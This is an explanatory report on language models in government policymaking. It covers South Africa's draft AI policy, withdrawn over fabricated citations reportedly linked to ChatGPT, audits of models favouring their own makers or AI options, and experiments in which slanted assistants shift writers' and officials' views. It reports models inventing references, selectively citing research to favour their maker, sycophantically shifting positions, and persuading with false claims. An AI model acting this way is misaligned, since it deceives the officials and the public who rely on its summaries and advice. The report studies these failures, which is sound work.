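### The comments on the US AI Action Plan

The US government received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, a set of federal policy recommendations released in July 2025. The White House published the comments but did not explain in its announcement how officials read them or whether they used AI to do so.

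The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from about 755 organisations. The plan includes investment in AI education and in energy for data centres, which many organisations had asked for. It does not include a federal privacy law or safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, though many had asked for those too. Opposing "woke AI" became one of the plan's main concerns, although only a few organisations had made it a priority.

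Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies infringing copyright, according to the IAPP, but the plan does not mention copyright. President Trump discussed copyright in his speech announcing the plan, so poor reading of the comments can't explain the omission.

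## Cases in which AI policies were drafted with AI

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it sixteen days later, after the news outlet News24 found that it cited academic articles that do not exist. Officials have since said that colleagues used ChatGPT on the document.

### The false references

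At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy were false, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*. Some named journals that don't exist, and others cited articles that real journals had never published. The editors of *AI & Society*, the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* confirmed to News24 that their journals had not published the articles attributed to them.

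At least six of the 67 entries (9%) in the reference list of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) were false. Twenty-eight of the entries are comments on an earlier policy framework from companies, universities and others, rather than research. Without these, the false share rises to at least 15% of the remaining 39.

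The entries for the three journals all put the title in quotation marks and give neither a web address nor a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals assign to an article. Eight other entries have the same format, whereas 24 of the 28 remaining works have a web address or a DOI. The eleven entries may have come into the draft together from a single source, although some of them could be genuine. One of the eleven lists two works from different publishers as one, so it seems unlikely that anyone proofread the list.

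An official could have looked up all 39 works in an afternoon, at five minutes each. Yet the draft got through the department, the minister's office and Cabinet, which approved it in late March, and the department learned of the problem from the press. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi later said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. But according to ITWeb, he also told MPs that nobody in his office had checked the references one by one. The reviewers presumably read for substance and assumed that somebody else had checked the sources.

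### What the draft said about human oversight

The draft described its preparation as "evidence-based". According to a summary by the law firm Deneys, it required a human in the loop. It also called for accountability for an AI system's results to be traceable to a particular official or organisation. When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he said the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight" of AI was critical.

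Many commentators found the mistake ironic, but the draft's rules might not have prevented it even if they had been in force. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes the oversight requirement as covering critical decisions made by AI, in which a person should be able to step in and overrule the system. For much more ordinary uses, such as an official asking a chatbot to tidy up a document, the draft mostly promised guidelines and training that the government had yet to develop.

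### What is known about ChatGPT's part

Malatsi's account became firmer over the following month. In his withdrawal statement, he said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In May he told Parliament that generative AI had been used irresponsibly in the drafting. iAfrica reports that at a committee hearing on 26 May, he said staff had failed to disclose their use of AI in preparing the policy, especially in the references.

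At the same hearing, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, said officials had indicated that ChatGPT was used to edit the document. She added that the department had found the source of the false references, but would not say more until its investigation ended. Editing shouldn't add new articles to a reference list, so either someone asked ChatGPT for more than editing, or the references came from somewhere else.

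| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The draft cited articles that do not exist | Three journal editors and the department's own inquiry | Established |
| Officials used ChatGPT to edit the draft | The director-general's report of what officials told her | Admitted, without details |
| A language model invented the references | Their form, and the minister's statements | Very likely |
| A language model wrote most of the draft | Inferred from the false references | Unknown |

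DLA Piper goes as far as the last row, suggesting from the references that AI tools generated the draft. The references don't establish this, because someone could write 80 pages by hand and then ask a chatbot for a few more sources, or have a chatbot write all 80 pages and attach a list of genuine ones. The draft is long enough to test with a classifier like the one Suvanto and colleagues used on parliamentary texts, but the classifier might be unable to distinguish text that a model wrote from text that a model only reworded.

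### Changes of meaning inside the draft

The false references received most of the attention, but the draft has other errors that are more directly relevant to policy. Many sections consist of a few introductory paragraphs followed by a list of proposed measures. The introductions mostly restate the lists, and some of the restatements change the meaning.

| Subject | List of measures | Introduction |
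|---|---|---|
| Pilot tests of AI policies | To "identify risks" before wide adoption | To "create risks" before wider use |
| National AI Safety Institute | To advance "the science of AI safety" | To establish "the art of AI safety" |
| Intellectual property | Covers the use of copyrighted works to train language models, and watermarks to protect developers | Mentions only the watermarks that protect developers |

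Readers would soon recognise a government's stated plan to create risks as a mistake. ChatGPT seldom picks such poor synonyms, so the wording in the first two rows may have come from a cruder paraphrasing tool or a person in a hurry.

The omission in the third row is more serious, although the text reads perfectly well. Whether developers may train models on copyrighted works is among the most disputed questions in AI policy, and it was the whole subject of the British consultation. Someone who read only the introduction would think that South Africa's concern was to protect the developers. A single omission isn't evidence of slant, and a person may have made it. Readers can spot it only because the department printed the longer version a page later, and ministers' briefings don't usually include one.

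Malatsi told MPs that a reasonable amount of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested" before News24's report (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*). But by then the draft had been open for comment for only about two weeks out of two months, and organisations tend to send detailed responses near the deadline. The technology investor Stafford Masie had also criticised the draft in an open letter, warning that it put governance ahead of infrastructure and could regulate South Africa out of the global AI economy.

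### Discipline and the expert panel

Malatsi had promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and for quality control. By the hearing in late May, the department had suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated. Jordan-Dyani stressed that suspension did not imply guilt. MPs worried that the two might become scapegoats for a failure of oversight higher up. They had some reason to worry, since Malatsi himself told them that the department had no system for checking whether documents contained undisclosed AI output, so officials had few rules to follow. The department has since begun to enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use.

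Malatsi also appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel members are unpaid and advise the minister, while a team inside the department redrafts the policy. At the end, the panel gives an opinion on whether the new draft reflects its recommendations.

According to Mzekandaba, one of the panel's tasks is to recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones. This reverses the usual order of research, in which the evidence comes before the claim. If a sentence in the draft rests on an article that doesn't exist, there may never have been any evidence for it. A diligent expert can usually find some published work that agrees with a general statement about AI, and citing it would make the sentence look better supported than it is. It would be safer to remove the claim and restore it only if a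 fresh review of the evidence supports it. The panel can do this too, since its mandate includes assessing whether the draft's positions are sound and recommending what to remove.

In a statement on the withdrawal, the country's national science academy asked for more scientific rigour and expert oversight (ASSAf, 2026). The academy's own comments on the earlier framework are the first entry in the draft's reference list.

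### A later and probably lighter policy

In May the department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. As of late October, the drafting team had until 30 November to submit its text to the minister, and Cabinet was due to receive it by March 2027 (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The public will see the draft only after Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

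The department was due to update MPs about the AI policy redraft on 17 November, but the acting director-general was at a technology festival and the official in charge of the policy said she had no mandate to lead the briefing. iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reports that the committee postponed the item and decided to demand an explanation.

The policy's content may change as well. The law firm Fasken, in its bulletin *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, expected the general direction to stay much the same once the department had dealt with the citations, because the 2024 framework still applied. In July, however, Jeanette Morwane, the official leading the redraft, described a deliberately light approach in which each sector of the economy would write its own AI strategy. TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* reports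 that the department was also reconsidering the seven new institutions proposed in the withdrawn draft, including an AI ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Morwane said the original principles and vision remained intact.

The false references probably aren't the reason for this change. The chair of the parliamentary committee also wanted fewer new bodies, and the consultation might have led to the same result. But the withdrawal gave opponents of the institutions a second chance before anyone had to defend the first draft in public, and it gave AI companies most of another year without a national policy. The errors could help one side by stopping the process, even though the invented articles had no particular political tendency and nobody has suggested that anyone planted them.

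### Bills that legislators wrote with ChatGPT

Before the South African case, several legislators had openly used ChatGPT to draft AI legislation. In 2023 a Massachusetts state senator introduced a bill to regulate models like ChatGPT and acknowledged ChatGPT's help in its title. The same year, a member of the US House of Representatives introduced a resolution about AI that ChatGPT had written in full, and legislators in Costa Rica used ChatGPT to draft a bill to regulate AI. The Massachusetts bill did not become law, and the House did not adopt the resolution, which would only have expressed an opinion.

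Arizona's 2024 law on deepfakes had more practical effect, although ChatGPT contributed less to it. The law's sponsor used the model for the part that defines a deepfake. Definitions determine which products and people a law covers, and a slightly narrower one can exempt a whole class of software. A model's slant could therefore matter a good deal here, and few legislators would notice it in text that looks technical.

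Because these sponsors disclosed that they had used AI to draft their bills, critics knew which text to examine. The sponsors were also partly making a point about the technology, so their bills are a poor guide to how legislators use chatbots when they do so quietly to save time.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

Similar failures on other subjects came to light in much the same way. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 cited studies that did not exist, and journalists reported the false citations a week after its release. In Australia, an academic noticed false references in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the government, and the press reported them within two months. Deloitte later acknowledged using a language model. In Britain, a West Midlands Police briefing about visiting football fans cited a match that never took place. About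 three months later, after questions from MPs, the force's chief constable admitted that Microsoft Copilot had produced the claim.

In South Africa, as in these three cases, outsiders exposed the error after the institution's own checks had missed it. Each error was a claim that a particular thing existed or had happened, which a reader could disprove by searching a journal's website or a list of fixtures, without expert knowledge or access to the drafts. Once an editor had said that an article never appeared, the government could no longer dispute the error.

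### The selection problem

An omitted argument is far harder to find than a false statement. If a model had left the strongest case for compulsory testing out of South Africa's draft, checking the draft's claims would not have revealed the omission. A reader would have had to know the argument already, notice that it was missing, and show that a model had dropped it rather than that officials had found it unconvincing. Even then, the department could have replied that no policy can cover everything.

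The number of known failures of any type depends on how often the failure occurs and how easy it is to discover:

known cases = actual cases × chance of discovery

Suppose that governments publish 1,000 documents written with the help of language models. Fifty contain a false reference, and 200 leave out an important argument because of a slant in the model. If readers discover 60% of the false references and 1% of the omissions, there will be 30 known cases of false references and two of slanted omissions. Judging by the known cases, false references would seem 15 times as common as slanted omissions, when the omissions are actually four times as common. These numbers are invented, and slanted omissions could just as well be rare. Since the known cases would look similar either way, we can learn very little from them about how common slanted omissions are.

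Known cases may also give the wrong idea of who is at risk. A department that publishes a false reference has usually not checked the model's work at all. More careful departments remove the false references and never appear in the news, but an official who looks up every citation can still accept the model's choice of which arguments to include. Checking references is the easiest habit to adopt after a scandal, and software can do much of it. If governments check references widely, cases like South Africa's should become rarer, but that would not show that slant had become rarer too.

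## What audits find about how models treat AI, their makers and their own text

Audits, which compare a model's answers to similar requests, suggest that recent models overrate AI in some estimates and that some models treat the company that made them more leniently. Most of these effects are small, and several companies' models show none. The auditors used short questions and narrow tasks, which are quite different from writing a briefing for a minister.

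### Recommending AI

Besides their salary test, Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models 100 questions that didn't mention AI, requesting the five best options in investment, study, careers or start-ups. Three-quarters of the lists included an AI option, usually in first place. AI appeared in nearly every list about study and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investment. This doesn't establish a bias, because AI may have been a reasonable answer. Every question also asked for the best or most promising options at present, and other researchers have found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

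The salary test has a clearer benchmark. The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11% and for similar non-AI jobs by 3.5%. But the benchmark is the prevailing wage listed in US visa paperwork, which is a standard rate for the occupation and area rather than the salary the employer paid. The researchers also matched the jobs by occupation, state and wage level, so the standard rates for AI and non-AI jobs could hardly differ much. If employers pay AI specialists above the standard rate, some of the apparent bias reflects accurate knowledge of the market.

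A third test avoids this problem by using counts. The models received facts about American college programmes and estimated how many degrees and other credentials each programme would award in a year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. Very small programmes strongly affect this measure, and about a third of the records had no graduates. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to about 15%.

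As in the salary test, all 11 models leaned towards AI, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in mid-2026. An official who asked such a model to estimate the economic benefits of AI might therefore get an inflated figure, which would make restrictions look more expensive. However, the researchers gave the models no documents or web search, whereas an official would normally supply at least some evidence. They also switched off or minimised the step-by-step reasoning that models can do before answering.

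### How models discuss their own makers

Finke and Casper's 25 prompts included several that an official might write, such as a plain request for a summary, a question about whether the news was a reason to regulate the company more, and a request to propose policies for regulators. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company.

The researchers corrected for how serious each company's scandals were and how favourably each model treated companies in general, so their results measure only the extra favour that models showed their own maker. The table converts these results into points on the five-point scale, where the largest possible difference is 4.

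| Company | Extra favour, average of three models | Leading model tested | Extra favour, that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.59 | Grok 4.3 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.19 |
| Anthropic | 0.19 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | 0.14 | GPT-5.5 | 0.12 |
| Alibaba | 0.02 | Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.00 |
| Meta | −0.01 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.07 |
| Google | −0.04 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 |

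The averages for Alibaba, Meta and Google are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nobody would notice a difference of 0.14 points in a single answer, but it could shift thousands of answers in the same direction. The averages cover all 25 prompts, so the effect on summaries or questions about regulation could be larger or smaller.

One of the most favourable answers came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether DeepSeek should face more regulation as a result. The model answered no, because the claim came from a competitor and had not been proved, and added that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." The position is defensible, and an official who read only this answer would have no reason to suspect bias.

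The models that did the scoring showed no sign of favouring their own makers. An OpenAI model, for example, scored answers about OpenAI no more generously than other companies' models did. The scoring models had detailed marking instructions and a much narrower task than the models they scored. Sorting consultation responses into fixed themes may therefore carry less risk of this bias than drafting advice, but one null result on a different task is weak evidence.

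Two of the Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and suggested treating their answer with scepticism. None of the other models did this. A keyword search also found that the Claude models questioned whether a story was real in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. Some of the stories were too recent for the models to know about, but correcting for this barely changed the measured favouritism.

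Betley and colleagues got broadly similar results for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI, whose models showed no bias in most of the tests. They warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's biases than those of other models.

### How models treat regulation

A model could favour its own maker without favouring weaker rules for the whole industry. The evidence on regulation in general is mixed, and little of it is about AI.

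When Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposed US rules, only 21% to 33% of the models' claims matched a point a real commenter had made. On those points, the models agreed more with government and industry than with labour groups and advocates. The gap remained even when the researchers told the models to argue more like labour advocates. Human commenters also agreed with labour less than with any other group, but the models showed this pattern more strongly. If models did the same with comments on an AI rule, they would tend to reproduce developers' arguments better than those of affected workers.

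Tests of general political opinions suggest the opposite. The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* reports that most of the chatbots in one study leaned "regulatory over libertarian". A model with that leaning might also support strict rules for AI companies, but it might equally treat AI as an exception.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) compares ten models with legally trained people at judging whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. The models agreed with the human judgements fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.62, but some gave higher compliance scores than the people did. These models may have been lenient towards AI, or they may have accepted what the documents said. Repeating the test with a law on another subject, such as food safety, would help separate the two explanations. The models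 tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Machine-written text and rival AI products

Some people and organisations now write their consultation responses with a chatbot. If the government's model favours machine-written text, it may rate their arguments as stronger or more relevant. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Laurito and colleagues as evidence that models acting as judges tend to favour AI-generated content. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes earlier studies in which models rated their own writing above that of other models. A model may favour its own text because the text is better or because the style is familiar. Some studies found that models still favoured their own judgements after researchers accounted for quality.

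All of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether models released in 2026 still prefer machine-written text. Sorting tools like Consult mostly assign labels rather than rate quality, so such a preference has less room to affect their results. It could matter more when a model picks the best arguments or quotations for a briefing.

Lehr and colleagues found that a model's preference among chatbots can depend on which one it has been told it is. They asked models to pair the names of rival chatbots with pleasant or unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name. When the researchers used the same model through the developer interface (API), the preference disappeared, apparently because nothing told the model that it was ChatGPT. The preference returned when they added a line stating the model's identity, and reversed when they told GPT-4o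 that it was a rival.

The same thing happened when the models assessed AI products. The researchers posed as a hospital and asked for a safety rating of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. They varied only the model powering the chatbot and the identity they gave GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o was told it was | Rating if GPT powered the chatbot | Rating if Gemini powered it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
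| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to its assigned identity in eight of 12 comparisons across the hospital scenario and two others, whereas GPT-4o did so in all 12. Both models are now old.

Betley and colleagues ran a related test on newer models. They had one model write four answers to each question, labelled the answers at random with the names of different models, and asked two AI agents to choose the best one. An unbiased agent would have chosen each name 25% of the time. On maths problems, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, favoured OpenAI's label on general questions but not on maths. Since one model had written all the answers, the agents were responding to the names rather than the text. This matters for AI policy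 because submissions often compare named models, as when a developer reports its safety results next to a rival's.

### Summaries of research

When a policy adviser asks a model which studies are relevant and what they found, the model can mislead without inventing anything, by choosing convenient studies or leaving out their caveats.

Betley and colleagues tested this with a question about changing jobs. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but less interesting offer from another, and asked only for the titles of relevant research papers, with a two-sentence summary of each. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to worry less about a dull offer. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

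The summaries of the paper changed too. One answer mentioned limits on how far an employee can transform an unsuitable role. Another left out these limits and stressed the freedom of a team leader, which was the job on offer. On a scale from 0 (definitely stay) to 100 (definitely leave), the summaries averaged 60 when Anthropic made the offer and 53 when Anthropic was the current employer. All the Claude models tested favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

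Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of cases. Fable 5 mentioned one in 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but its average answer was still not neutral.

If an official asked for research on compulsory testing of AI models, the selection of studies could likewise favour one side, even if every study were real and every summary defensible. However, career advice is very different from safety policy, and this test can detect only bias linked to particular companies. If a model overstated every study equally, the comparison would show no difference.

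### Tools that assess AI policy

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to score how strongly an AI bill emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The scores do not measure whether the bill is good or would work. A legislator could use them to see, for example, that a bill presented as a safety measure is mostly about supporting domestic industry.

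The researchers combined experts' views with statistical analysis of policy texts to write a detailed scoring guide for each goal. They argue that no policy analysis can be free of values, so they publish the criteria and weights for users to judge. This is better than asking a chatbot to rate a bill, because the chatbot's criteria are hidden and can change from one request to the next.

Carvão and colleagues also compared commercial language models with a model they had calibrated to their scoring guides, and concluded that the commercial ones "flatten" policies. Using a calibrated model as the standard makes the comparison repeatable, but if both models shared a slant, a commercial model could match the standard perfectly and still be wrong. A comparison with independent human scores would be more convincing. The researchers list three contributions, none of which is a test for slant on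 AI. They could test for it by rewriting a bill to regulate drug companies instead of AI companies, then checking whether the safety score changes.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, go further and use models to estimate which policies would reduce harm. They start with short stories, written by GPT-4 in 2024, about harms that AI might cause through the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public suggested remedies. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in force, and a second model scores both versions for how severe and widespread the harm is. The total score for a set of remedies is:

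score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The reduction in harm is 65% of the fall in severity plus 35% of the fall in spread. If severity falls from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale and spread falls from 4 to 3.5, the reduction is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

For political manipulation there were 31 possible remedies, which can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring combinations and varies them. It selected only a few cheap and popular remedies when they gave the three parts of the score equal weight, and many more when they gave priority to reducing harm.

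Members of the public rated the remedies, and the researchers adjusted the scoring model to match the public's earlier ratings of severity, spread and plausibility. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement (average kappa 0.48). They stress that the method measures perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that it should support decision-makers and never replace them.

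Matching the scoring model to people's ratings does not correct a slant in the model that rewrites the stories. If the rewriting model overstates how well voluntary labels on AI content would work and understates how well legal limits would, voluntary labels would score too high even if the scoring model rated the stories exactly as people would. The search could make this worse, because an algorithm that looks for the highest score among two billion combinations will tend to pick remedies that the rewriting model overrates. Checking for this slant would require comparing the rewritten stories with experts' forecasts or with the effects of similar policies that governments have already tried.

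### Why a test result may not carry over to a briefing

A small slant on test questions could become larger in a briefing, because a model may handle the same material several times. Suppose that an ordinary point has a 5% chance of being lost at each of four steps (sorting, summarising, analysing and drafting), while a point the model is slanted against has a 10% chance. About 81% of ordinary points would reach the final paper, but only 66% of the others, so a gap of five percentage points at each step would grow to more than 15. The slant could shrink if officials checked the text against the submissions after each step.

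A model's answers also depend on what the user says. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that most models that held a steady position under direct questioning gave it up when the user argued for the other side. A model may therefore support the clear recommendation in an official's draft, whatever its usual leaning. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that answers on contested subjects such as abortion changed with the user's stated politics. One system took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of the time with everyone else, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

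The standing instructions that the provider or the department gives a model before the user types anything can matter just as much. When Lehr and colleagues told models they were a fictional chatbot called Kingo, the models favoured Kingo and its fictional maker. A government tool that gives a model a new name might therefore weaken the model's bias towards its real maker, but it could also create a bias towards the department.

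Telling a model to be fair is unreliable. In Lehr and colleagues' tests of job candidates and AI products, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" reduced this only to 64.9%. Betley and colleagues had more success by changing what the agents read. Telling Claude Code and Codex to load only the columns they needed for a fair assessment removed the effect of the labels for Claude Code but not for Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it for both. A department could similarly delete company and model names from submissions before sorting them, although it would still be obvious who had written many of them.

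Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. On the five-point scale, DeepSeek's extra favour for its own maker was 0.26 points for R1, 0.53 for the later V3.2 and 0.19 for V4 Pro. OpenAI's barely changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. The newest model from each of the four companies with a measurable bias was the least biased, but most of the differences between versions were within the margin of error. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be improving, that newer ones may be better at recognising a test, or that the pattern is a coincidence. A department that relies on an audit would need to repeat it whenever its supplier changes the model, ideally with real files that the model is unlikely to treat as a test.

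## What experiments show about people who read or edit model text

Most government rules on language models rely on human review, in which a named person checks the text and is responsible for it. If that person reliably corrected slanted text, the biases that audits have found would matter much less. Researchers have tested whether people correct such problems by giving them a slanted assistant without telling them about the slant, and by giving professionals incorrect advice.

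### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the now very old GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. A critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

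The participants' opinions also changed, though less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence, since participants took just 11.5% of their sentences entirely from it. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds were 0.38 closer to the assistant's side than posts by people who wrote alone. For people who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20. Participants chose how long to spend, so the fast writers may have cared less about the question. But four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, so giving officials more time would probably not remove the influence.

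Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two more experiments, published in March 2026 by some of the same researchers. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. The effect also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so a model can influence a document that contains none of its words. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

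Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that his team warned people before and after the task that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped". This is discouraging for rules that rely on people being aware of the risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people who oversee certain AI systems to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A more specific warning, such as that a tool tends to leave out objections, might work better because readers would know what to look for.

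In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out their own ideas, and deciding whether to accept them became a large part of the work. When a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Similarly, an official who starts from a model's draft containing three options can reject any of them, but has less reason to think of a fourth.

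### Deciding after consulting a model

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, which is sensible but probably not enough. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans act as a city mayor and divide spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants submitted a first budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and submitted a final one. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

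Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved about the same amount the other way. All had committed to their own budgets before they saw the model's comments.

The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different subjects. For instance, the conservative model's output focused more on citizens' safety, and the liberal model's more on an equitable society. A reviewer looking for false statements could have missed this difference.

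In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those who used a slanted model said it was biased when asked, but it swayed them about as much as it swayed the other users of that model. The researchers caution that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The 54% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same of the neutral model. Noticing a slant could still be more useful in a ministry than in this experiment, because an official who notices it can warn colleagues or rewrite the text.

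A change of opinion doesn't always mean the model was slanted. In another of Fisher and colleagues' tasks, people used the model to learn about obscure policies such as the Lacey Act of 1900. On policies that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. They may have learned something that made the policy more attractive.

Summaries can also influence people who have other sources in front of them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes and policy support towards its position. Placing the summary at the top of the page increased the shift in attitudes but not in policy support. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that 278 people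 who read Amazon's AI summaries and customer reviews preferred the reviews, but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The summary in a briefing may therefore still influence a minister even when the original submissions are attached.

Researchers chose the slant in most of these experiments. Summaries from an ordinary model may be less slanted than the original text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles and found them less politically biased than the articles.

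### Persuasion of the public

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive models are when instructed to persuade. The 6,923 participants exchanged messages with either a person or a recent model, without being told which. In three experiments, the person or model argued for a position on UK policy. The models moved participants' agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

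The models seem to have beaten the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

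These results don't transfer directly to government briefings. The researchers told the models to persuade people, while a slant in a briefing may be weak and unintended. A two-page briefing also has no room for 37 claims, and a minister can't converse with it, whereas the policy conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. But an official who researches a subject with a chatbot does have that kind of conversation, and may repeat the chatbot's arguments in the briefing.

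In other respects, a briefing could be the riskier setting. People who hear an argument for one side can usually tell that someone is trying to persuade them, but a minister expects a briefing to be neutral. The public also hears from the other side, whereas the briefing may be the only account of the submissions that the minister reads. The effects in the experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but less so about briefings, because a minister may decide within days of reading one and the decision can last for years.

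### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have corrected it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using an AI system's suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The task resembles checking consultation labels, where Scottish reviewers could accept Consult's labels by doing nothing.

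Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

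| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the original image every time, so access to the source did not guarantee that they would correct the error. However, rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a reviewer can settle many factual claims in a briefing by looking them up.

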